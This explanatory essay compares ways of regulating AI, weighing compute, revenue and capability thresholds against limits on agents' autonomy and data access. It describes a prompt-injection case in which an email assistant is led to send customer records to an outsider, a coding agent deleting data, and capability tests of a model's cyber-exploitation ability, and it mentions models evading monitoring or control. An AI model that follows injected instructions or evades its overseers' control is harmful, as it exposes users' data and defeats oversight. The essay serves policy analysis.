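# Regulating AI agents by autonomy and data access instead of model size or capability

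## What a rule on AI can attach to

Regulating AI agents by autonomy and access means limiting what an AI system may do without a person's approval, where it may operate, and which tools and data it may use. Most laws written for the largest AI models instead apply once a model, or the company behind it, passes a threshold for training computation, performance on dangerous tasks, or annual revenue. Some observers expect regulators to move from those thresholds towards limits on agents, and others argue that they should.

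The question is recent. When Shamir (2024) called for governance specific to agents in *AI Agents*, he noted that most leading AI companies planned to release more agent-like models within a year and that few governments had made any plans for them. Less than two years later, in *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) described agents as mainstream products that write software, conduct business and handle personal tasks, and noted that the European Union drew up its AI Act before agents came into wide use.

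### Models and agents

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, set during training. It turns an input such as a question into an output such as a paragraph. On its own, a model cannot open a web page or send a message. An AI agent is a system that uses a model to plan actions and carry them out through tools such as browsers, email, code or payments.

The difference is in the software around the model, which engineers have begun to call the harness. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), a United Nations University report, describes it as the layer through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps track of its work and has effects outside itself. A Chinese legal commentary, Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, describes a typical run, in which the user states a goal and the agent breaks it into steps, then uses a mailbox, a database, a payment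 interface or a code repository to carry them out.

A user can usually correct a chatbot's wrong answer. But according to a policy brief from George Mason University (2026), an agent that deletes a file or makes a payment may have done something irreversible before anyone can step in.

Lawyers have no agreed definition of agentic AI, as Mondaq's *New Governance Frameworks Offer A Roadmap For Managing Risks* acknowledges, and the boundary between a model and the system around it is also blurred. One company may train the model, another may add tools and memory, and a third may use the result. Here "developer" means the company that builds the model or the agent, and "deployer" means the organisation that uses it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) warns that if a law leaves the boundary vague, duties fall on the wrong company, on two companies at once, or on nobody. It recommends that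 the law specify what it regulates, who is responsible, and which changes to a system bring new duties.

### Triggers and requirements

A rule's trigger is the fact that brings a model, system or company under it, and its requirement is what the covered party must do. The two can concern different things. For example, a law might require rest breaks for drivers of lorries above a certain weight. The trigger is the lorry's weight, but the requirement addresses driver fatigue.

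Under the EU AI Act, a trigger based on a model's size can already lead to a requirement about agents. The Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a designation based mainly on advanced capabilities. The proxy for those capabilities is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. The voluntary code of practice that details these duties goes well beyond the model itself. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, developers who follow the code test their models with tools attached, and some of the safeguards they can use operate on the agent.

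A rule can also use access as the trigger and include capability testing in what it requires. FedScoop's *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, a commentary on the US government's use of AI, proposes that controls should grow with what a system can reach and change. Agents that run code in live systems, enter sensitive networks or alter important records are at the top of its ladder. An agency would have to obtain an independent evaluation of an agent's capability and security before granting it that much authority.

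A call to regulate "by access instead of size" could therefore mean that access should decide who the law covers, or only that the law should require whoever it covers to limit access. Someone could, without contradiction, favour a compute threshold for deciding who is covered and access limits as what the law requires of them.

### Size, capability, autonomy, access and use

Either half of a rule can refer to size, capability, autonomy, access or use. Size is the scale of the training run or of the company, which legislators measure by training compute or revenue. Capability is what a model can do, and a capability threshold is a level of performance on a dangerous task at which extra safeguards are required. Autonomy is how much an agent decides and does without a person directing or approving it. Access is where an agent operates and which tools and data it can reach. Use is the purpose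 the system serves. The EU AI Act relies on use when it classes systems as high-risk because their makers intend them for fields such as the administration of justice or access to education.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists several laws that predate the debate about agents and apply regardless of a model's size. For instance, EU data-protection law applies whenever an agent processes personal data in operation, and the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity applies if an agent works for an organisation that the directive classes as essential or important.

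An agent's autonomy and its access can vary separately, though the agents that worry people most tend to have plenty of both. A coding agent may have access to a company's entire infrastructure but still ask a person to approve each command. Another may work unsupervised for days inside an isolated copy where it can't damage anything of value. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released a draft of its voluntary framework for agents in January 2026. According to Mondaq's summary, the framework treats an agent's autonomy separately from its "action-space", meaning the tools and systems that the agent may or may not access.

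A permission is what someone has authorised an agent to read, change, send or run, which is often less than what the agent is technically able to do. In an example from the Chinese commentary on Mondaq, a customer-service agent is meant to look up orders, but its tools also let it issue refunds, and it does so. Under least privilege, an old principle in computer security, a user or program gets only the permissions its task needs, so this agent could only read order records. An access rule makes such limits mandatory by restricting where an agent may operate or which tools and data it may use.

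### One model in three deployments

Suppose that three organisations license the same model from the same developer.

One of them uses it as a summariser. An employee pastes in a document, the model returns a summary, and the employee decides what to do with it. The summary may be wrong, and the employee may act on the mistake, but the model has no tools, so it can have further effects only through what a person does.

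Another organisation uses the same model as an email assistant that reads the inbox, searches the web and sends messages without asking for approval. A stranger could email it hidden instructions to collect customer records and send them to an outside address. The assistant might follow these instructions as though they came from its user, which security researchers call prompt injection, and no employee would need to do anything for the records to be sent. The damage can spread further if the assistant also draws on documents and other office software. The World Economic Forum's *From chatbots to personal assistants* (2026) warns that weak permissions let a compromise cascade across connected systems.

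The third organisation uses it as a coding agent with credentials to a live system that customers are using. A misread instruction or a malicious web page could lead the agent to delete a database or cause an outage.

| | Summariser | Email assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Same | Same | Same |
| The model's test scores | Same | Same | Same |
| Autonomy | None; a person acts on the summary | Sends messages without approval | Runs commands without approval |
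| Access | The text that the user pastes in | Inbox, web, outgoing mail | Code, credentials, live system |
| Use | Reading aid | Correspondence | Software maintenance |
| Harm that the deployment makes possible | A reader relies on a false summary | Private data reaches an outsider | Lost data, interrupted service |

A threshold on compute or test scores gives the same result in all three columns because the model is the same. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that some risks arise only once a model is used in a particular agent, with particular tools and in a particular environment, and that the developer cannot fully foresee them.

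The example holds the model fixed and varies everything around it, so it shows that access affects harm but doesn't rule out that the model does too. A more capable model with the coding agent's credentials might do far more damage, or might make fewer mistakes. Any harm that requires only text, such as advice that helps a malicious user, is possible in all three deployments.

### The argument for the shift

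The case for moving from size and capability to autonomy and access comes down to five premises:

1. The size of a model no longer tracks the risk that it poses.
2. Nobody can measure capability well enough for a rule to rest on the result.
3. The harm that an agent can do depends on its autonomy and its access.
4. Lawmakers can specify autonomy and access, and regulators can enforce limits on them.
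5. Limits on autonomy and access cover the risks that matter.

If all five claims hold, rules on AI should attach to autonomy and data access instead of size and capability. The claims come from different people, who often make them for different purposes.

Model size was useful to regulators. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that large training runs use scarce chips and energy, so governments could see who was building what, and that statistical regularities known as scaling laws let them predict roughly how capable the result would be. Premise 1 is that this link between size and risk has broken. This could be because small models have become as capable as large ones, or because harm depends less on capability than legislators supposed. *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) asserts both, arguing that smaller models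 sometimes match larger ones and that a low-compute system in a sensitive setting may do more harm than a high-compute model that never leaves a research lab.

On capability, Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues argue in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI* (2026) that many existing evaluation practices suit agents badly, because agents act over long periods, interact with their surroundings and pursue open-ended goals. Premise 2 is a stronger claim, because a poor measurement can still be good enough for a legal threshold if it errs in predictable ways.

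Support for premise 3 comes from Gardhouse and colleagues, who tie an agent's risks to its environment, tools and permissions, and from press coverage of the security incidents of 2026. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* concludes from those incidents that risk depends on credentials, tools and network access, and "not only on the model". The word "only" implies that access is one cause of harm among others, which is a reason to add access rules to the existing thresholds, but replacing the thresholds would require a stronger claim.

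Premise 4 rests on the idea that permissions are software settings, so a company can list them and an inspector can check the list. FedScoop's commentary argues that every agent the US government buys should come with an "authority statement" listing its credentials, its network reach, the data it can see, its rights to run code and communicate externally, and the actions it can take without human approval.

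The argument relies most on premise 5, whose truth depends partly on whose worries count. A company afraid of leaking customer records and a government afraid of engineered pathogens will not mean the same thing by "the risks that matter". Shamir contrasted a chatbot that could give someone instructions for a bioweapon with an agent that might carry them out. A limit on tools directly restricts the agent, but it is much less clear what it does about the chatbot.

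Even if the objections to size and capability are right, they don't show that access should replace the present triggers. Critics of those triggers have proposed other replacements. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers as companies, whatever their models or the uses of those models. The Center for Data Innovation, which also criticizes current legal definitions of frontier models, wants the US Congress to commission a better definition based on capability.

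### Who recommends it, and who predicts it

*Shaping global governance of AI agents* (2026), by Signé and Yee Amezaga, is one of the more prominent statements of the case. Published by the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, it describes how agents strain existing models of governance and what practical oversight should look like. According to a Chinese account of the article, 虎嗅网's *从管模型到管行为* (2026), they think governance should shift its focus from a model's output to what a system did, why it had permission to do it, and who should answer for it. The account says they also emphasise checks at several points while an agent is running, with monitoring, logs, escalation and redress, and the importance of the people affected by an agent's actions. Permission is one of their three questions, but much of the rest concerns monitoring agents and assigning responsibility, which a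 regulator could do without limiting access.

The "data-centric" governance that Frazier and Reddie propose is further from access rules than their title suggests. It concerns the data that a model learned from and whether that data suits the intended purpose, not the data that an agent can open while working. They argue that AI rules should follow the context of use, and compare a heavy Ford F-150 pickup driven at 10 mph by careful adults with a fleet of small Fiats driven at 90 by inexperienced teenagers. The Fiats are the greater danger, and the law rightly sets the same speed limit for both vehicles. They would also keep compute thresholds in a secondary role, as a prompt for closer scrutiny.

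Gardhouse and colleagues come closest to the full argument. They object that under the AI Act, an agent can gain new tools and become more dangerous without its developer or deployer taking on heavier duties. They also object that the California and New York laws focus on large developers and so could miss capable agents from small ones. They recommend looking at the tools, permissions and interfaces that shape what agents do, then drawing on the law that already governs them, such as contract, tort and financial regulation. This approach may not require a new statute on agents.

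All of these are recommendations. When Gardhouse and colleagues write that policymakers "will need to change course", they are advising anyone who wants to govern agents effectively, though the wording sounds like a prediction. Whether regulators will change course is a separate question. Legislators might adopt access rules after an alarming incident, or because such rules are easy to explain, even if premise 5 is false. They might also keep their compute thresholds for decades despite a sound argument for dropping them, because a number in a statute is simple to apply and tedious to renegotiate.

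The recommendation has to be judged by its premises, and the forecast by what governments have adopted, including whether they have changed what triggers each rule or what it requires. A binding law triggered by an agent's access would be strong evidence for the forecast. A law that keeps a compute threshold and adds a duty to restrict agents' tools would support only the more modest forecast that requirements are changing. Voluntary guidance such as Singapore's is even weaker evidence, because a company can ignore it without breaking any law.

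## Thresholds on training compute and company revenue

The EU AI Act and the newest AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois all use training compute to decide which models they cover. The three state laws also take the developer's revenue into account. They call models above their compute threshold "frontier" models, the industry's term for the most advanced models of the day. If premise 1 is right and a model's size no longer tracks its risk, training compute is a poor basis for deciding which models these laws cover.

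### Why lawmakers chose compute

Legislators wanted to find models with dangerous abilities before release, and preferably before training. At that stage there is nothing to test, but the developer already knows roughly how much computation it is about to pay for. The usual estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that the model learns from. The 6 comes from counting operations. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

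A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP

This is just over the EU's threshold of 10^25. The three states set theirs at 10^26, which the same developer would reach by training a trillion-parameter model on the same amount of text. The formula covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The later stages, in which developers improve the model, have become a larger part of total training compute.

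An early estimate of training compute is useful to a regulator only if it helps predict what the model will be able to do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, gives the fullest argument that it does. It notes that under the scaling laws, a model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly as training compute grows, while practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved sharply. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, but the article argues that all-or-nothing results are often what matters, since a sum is either right or wrong. If dangerous abilities can also appear abruptly, there is a case for examining the models with the most compute most closely, even when nobody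 knows what regulators will find.

Compute is also expensive to use and hard to hide. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. Cloud providers already bill customers by the hour for each chip, and a regulator could use the billing records to check a developer's figures. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after California's governor vetoed an earlier bill in 2024, considers secret training runs very unlikely because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and lie to the government about it, with a good chance of getting caught. Honest companies could still report different numbers for similar work because the industry has no agreed standard for measuring training compute.

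### What the four laws cover and require

The EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The count includes all compute used to improve the model before deployment, such as for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission can raise or lower the threshold, and it can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act's rules for high-risk systems and uses are separate and don't depend on compute.

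California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law adopts key elements of a report that a state expert group issued earlier that year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), has two tiers. Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". That developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests models for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies,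 and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models.

The law largely lets the company decide what its framework contains. According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

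New York adopted California's thresholds only after amending its RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The first version selected developers by compute and by the money invested in a model (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Hochul objected that it would place broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". The amendments addressed her concerns by aligning the law with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, sets the thresholds at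 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours, and gives enforcement work to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The act repeats the two thresholds and adds a yearly audit by an outside firm with no financial interest in the developer. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the audit requirement as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. In New York and Illinois, a large frontier developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold do not face these fines.

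| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trigger | Over 10^25 FLOP, or a Commission decision | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| Revenue trigger for heavier duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Date of effect | 2 August 2025 for these duties | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
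| Main duties | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Safety framework, transparency and incident reports | As in California, plus a filing with the state every two years | As in California, plus a yearly filing and outside audit |
| Deadline for incident reports | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

The three state laws do cover autonomy in their definition of catastrophic risk. The definition includes a model that, with "no meaningful human oversight", carries out a cyberattack or commits an act that would be a serious crime if a human did it. It also includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user. A large developer therefore has to consider what its model might do as an agent. But a company that buys access to the model and gives it credentials to a live system has no duties under these laws unless it also trains frontier models.

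### Does training compute still track risk?

Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1 as evidence against compute thresholds. OpenAI released the model in September 2024, the same month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The company had trained o1 to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Many people had expected OpenAI's next advance to come from a much larger training run instead. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, o1 performed significantly better than any other leading model, particularly in mathematics and coding. A much smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many leading models in both areas, and SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

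These models also do better on many tasks when they run for longer. The computation a model uses while it runs, called run-time or inference compute, depends on who is running it and how much they want to spend, and it doesn't count toward the training total. A deployer could run an agent for longer, or run a hundred copies of a small model on different parts of a task, without bringing the model any closer to the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask why anyone should assume that such a group is less dangerous than one large model.

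Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, found that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2025. A fixed compute threshold could therefore cover an older model and miss the same company's newer flagship. But one pair of models is weak evidence that scale no longer matters, because a developer that finds a way to improve a model with less compute can later apply the same method to a bigger model.

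The enacted laws address part of this objection. In July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan warned that post-training, the stages after pretraining, had grown from about 1 percent of a training budget to perhaps 10 to 20 percent, and that observers expected it to grow further. All three state laws now count reinforcement learning and fine-tuning towards the 10^26 total, and the EU's count is at least as broad. None of the four counts includes run-time compute.

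It is also unclear which computation does count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the computation it spent generating synthetic data, or on a failed stretch of training that it had to repeat. They also ask how to treat a small model whose efficient design came from research by a large, covered model. The EU explicitly includes computation spent generating synthetic data, while the state definitions don't mention it. A company close to the threshold would have an incentive to choose the reading that kept it below.

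A fixed compute threshold becomes a worse measure of ability the longer it stays in place. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that improvements in algorithms are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months, or multiplying it by 16 over three years. A level of ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would then take about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold. Improvements after pretraining can widen the gap, since the same article estimates that they are equivalent to 5 to 30 times more training compute.

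The largest training runs keep growing, so the threshold also covers more models that are no longer at the frontier. No known model had passed 10^26 when the Institute's article came out. A handful had by the time Illinois passed its law, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A regulator that leaves the threshold unchanged could be reading reports on many ordinary models while more efficient ones with dangerous abilities go unexamined.

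Some dangerous models take relatively little compute to train. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-design tool, to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it, it produced tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed a tiny fraction of the compute of a leading language model. To account for such models, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. But it is hard to verify how much biological data went into a model, and below some level of compute, no threshold is practical.

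For these reasons, compute is a much worse guide to an individual model's risk than it seemed a few years ago. Premise 1 is the stronger claim that size no longer tracks risk. The evidence doesn't support that for general-purpose models, where more training compute still tends to produce more ability when other factors are equal, although those factors now differ between models more often.

### Compute as a filter

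Defenders of compute thresholds concede most of these points. The Institute's article describes training compute as a proxy for risk and says that passing a threshold should only prompt further scrutiny. Transformer proposes that regulators have every model above the threshold tested for dangerous abilities, then restrict only the models found to have them.

A compute threshold avoids two problems with other ways of choosing which models to regulate. If the law applied to any model with dangerous abilities, every developer would have to run costly tests to find out whether the law covered it, and Transformer argues that this would ruin many startups. If regulators instead selected models by number of users, they would learn that number only after release. Transformer accepts, however, that compute thresholds are badly suited to harms such as non-consensual sexual imagery and racial bias,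 which need other rules.

Compute thresholds can also be updated. The European Commission can change its threshold, and California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the state's definitions. Lawmakers can also combine compute with other criteria, such as cost. SB 1047, in its final form, covered a model only if its training compute had also cost more than $100 million, so that cheaper chips would not gradually bring small developers under the law. A more ambitious idea would adjust the threshold for progress in algorithms, much as economists adjust prices for inflation, but nobody has agreed on how to calculate this "effective compute".

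Training-compute thresholds omit run-time compute, and this flaw is the hardest to fix. Transformer suggests that regulators could count run-time compute, but developers rarely publish the figures, and much of it depends on choices that customers make after release. Including it would also remove the main advantage of a training-compute threshold, which is that developers can know their obligations before training starts.

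A compute threshold can work as a filter even if it raises many false alarms, as long as it rarely misses a dangerous model. For now, dangerous new abilities in general-purpose models seem most likely to appear first at the few companies with the largest budgets, and those companies will usually have at least one model above the threshold. This is a good reason to keep compute as a trigger for the risks that the state laws call catastrophic, but it doesn't help with an ordinary model that someone has connected to a payment system.

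### Regulating the developer as a company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies based on their spending instead of trying to identify dangerous models. Their law would apply to any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and say a law could use spending on compute instead.

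Legislators can follow spending on this scale more easily than training methods, and the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. A covered company's small models, such as o1-mini, would fall under the same rules as its large ones. The company would also gain little by keeping its training runs just under a compute limit.

The proposal covers dangers that don't come from any single model. A company might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems. In another of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer removes dangerous biological knowledge from a highly capable agent but also has a much weaker model that still contains it. Each may be fairly safe alone, but the agent could draw on the weaker model. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's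 own processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug maker's conduct doesn't usually make a drug more dangerous once it has left the factory.

They are just as critical of laws triggered by use. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI involved in important decisions such as hiring. It defined these decisions so broadly that a business might have needed to write both documents before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement. Also, if training has left a model inclined to deceive people, its users generally cannot detect this, let alone correct it. An access rule that made each deployer responsible for judging how dangerous its agent was could have the same problem.

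The state laws adopt only part of this approach. They use revenue to help decide which companies have the heavier duties, but the required framework applies only to those companies' frontier models. A large developer's model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP falls outside the framework, however capable the model is. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents with such models but don't require it.

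A revenue threshold can also select the wrong companies. Suppose a new laboratory raises $5 billion from investors and trains a model above the compute threshold, but has hardly any customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover the laboratory fully, but in all three states it would have only the lighter duties until its revenue passed $500 million.

No version of the trigger covers a small company with a dangerous model. According to SB 53, models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and more legislation may then be needed. An entity-based law also leaves out most businesses that deploy agents, though it could require large developers to build limits on tools and data into the products they sell. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't present their proposal as a complete system, and they allow for some rules on models and uses.

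### Whether the triggers are changing

The newest state laws still use model size and company revenue as triggers. Within a year, California, New York and Illinois all settled on thresholds of 10^26 training operations and $500 million in revenue, while companies were already using agents. When New York amended the RAISE Act, it replaced a trigger based on the money invested in a model with one based on the company's revenue, which is unrelated to what an agent can access. A separate Illinois bill to limit developers' liability for critical harms also defined its models by size, with a threshold of 10^26 operations or $100 million in compute costs.

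This counts against the forecast that regulators will replace size with access. The three laws are not independent evidence, since New York aligned its law with California's and Illinois also used California's as its model. But the copying makes a later change less likely. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as "substantially harmonized" and as a de facto national standard, and a state that moved to a different trigger would give up that consistency. Levi and colleagues instead describe an "emerging patchwork". The federal government could also disrupt the arrangement. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

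The laws' requirements have changed more than their coverage. Illinois added outside audits, and New York's new office may consider further reporting and publication requirements. For example, it might ask large developers to report on the tools their agents can use, without changing the compute threshold.

California's first review of the law's definitions is due by 1 January 2027. The Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell before training or deployment if the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A threshold based on training compute does fairly well on all three criteria. One based on access would do badly on the first, because a developer cannot know before training which tools and data its customers will connect to the model.

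## Thresholds on what a model can do in tests

A capability threshold is based on tests of the model itself rather than on training compute, which is only a proxy for what the model can do. According to premise 2, nobody can measure capability well enough to base a rule on it. OpenAI's handling of its GPT-6 Astra model in August and September 2026 is a good test of that claim, because the company published a long account of its tests and its response to the results.

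### From a feared harm to a safeguard

To set a threshold, a developer first names a harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its obligations under AI laws, lists four kinds: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. Its scale for severe harm is close to the one in California's law.

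The developer then describes an ability that would make the harm much more likely. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a separate and voluntary policy, has two levels of capability, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-defended critical systems without human help.
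- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. An exploit is a working method of using a flaw to break in.

Testing these conditions directly would mean attacking real banks and power stations, so the developer chooses tasks that stand in for the ability and decides in advance what score would suggest that a model has reached the threshold. For example, OpenAI worries about models that could speed up AI research, so it tests whether they can find 41 real bugs from its own research experiments. Astra scored 78 percent, below the score OpenAI associates with the High level.

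Testers want to know the most that a model can do, so they give it tools and try different ways of prompting it. A model with safety training may refuse a dangerous task that it could have completed, so OpenAI counts refusals as successes in some tests and uses a version of the model that doesn't refuse in others. Even then, it treats the results as a lower bound, since somebody with better software or more time might get the model to do more.

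OpenAI says that some tests can help show that a model hasn't reached a threshold, but that a high score doesn't establish that it has. The company also considers attacks by human experts, tests by outside groups and the quality of the tests themselves before making what it calls "a holistic judgment". The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards. A model that reaches the High threshold needs them before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

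### How OpenAI designated Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra was Critical. Although it had only preliminary results, it restricted the model's network and tool access during development, moved testing into isolated environments, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model the company had designated at that level.

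Some of the evidence came from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. One of them, ExploitBench, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model receives a description of each flaw and its fix, and must turn the flaw into an attack. Astra scored 100 percent, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5 percent according to the programmer Simon Willison.

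However, the flaws were already public, so Astra's training data may have included them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then broke in using a different published flaw it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than Sol, and used two zero-days.

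OpenAI's experts also tested Astra on widely used software in a laboratory, which is closer to what the definition describes. They supplied source code and standard tools, let it run up to 64 helper agents, and were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra broke out of a browser's protections in 29 hours. The experts then realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the defences in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found a way to take full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

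Irregular, an outside security laboratory, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of the laboratory's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

The definition of Critical requires success against "many hardened real-world critical systems", but the expert tests that OpenAI describes in detail involve one browser and one operating system. It was up to OpenAI to decide whether that amounts to "many" and whether the targets were hardened enough. It chose the more cautious reading, but a company reluctant to call its model Critical could have argued the opposite from the same results.

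OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, first to selected organisations and then, over the following days, to paying users and software developers (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). It reserved the most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers, and a programme for vetted defenders, Daybreak Blue, was to follow. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to write a demonstration exploit under standard access and 92 percent under Daybreak Blue.

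OpenAI also runs automated monitors that check Astra's reasoning and actions when it uses tools, and they can stop it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

### Who sets the threshold

None of the four laws that use compute as a trigger sets a test score that a model must stay below. Capability testing matters mainly for the duties these laws place on developers they already cover.

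Under California's law, large developers choose the thresholds in their own safety frameworks. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with this law and as the public summary of its safety policy under the EU's voluntary code of practice. OpenAI wrote the framework's risk tiers itself, and the top tier for cyberattacks repeats the Critical definition almost word for word.

New York and Illinois will be able to fine large developers that break their own frameworks, so a threshold that a company sets for itself can become binding on it even though no legislator chose that threshold. Another company could set a looser threshold.

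A company can also change what happens when a model reaches its threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, the company could continue developing a model only if its risk was "high" or lower after safeguards. The current framework lets OpenAI continue developing a Critical model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. The change may be smaller than it looks, because the old rating also took safeguards into account, and OpenAI might have rated Astra below critical under it. But OpenAI replaced a rule for when to stop development with conditions for continuing it, and it didn't need a regulator's permission to do so.

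The thresholds are least developed for autonomy, which is what advocates of agent-specific rules care about most. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists "Long-range Autonomy" as a research category, meaning a possible source of severe harm that doesn't yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. The Frontier Governance Framework has tiers for loss of control, based on how long a model can work on its own and whether it can evade monitoring. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement.

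### Two scores for the same model

ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark places a model in unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the model has to work out both the rules and the goal. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisation gave Astra two scores on the same day, 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another.

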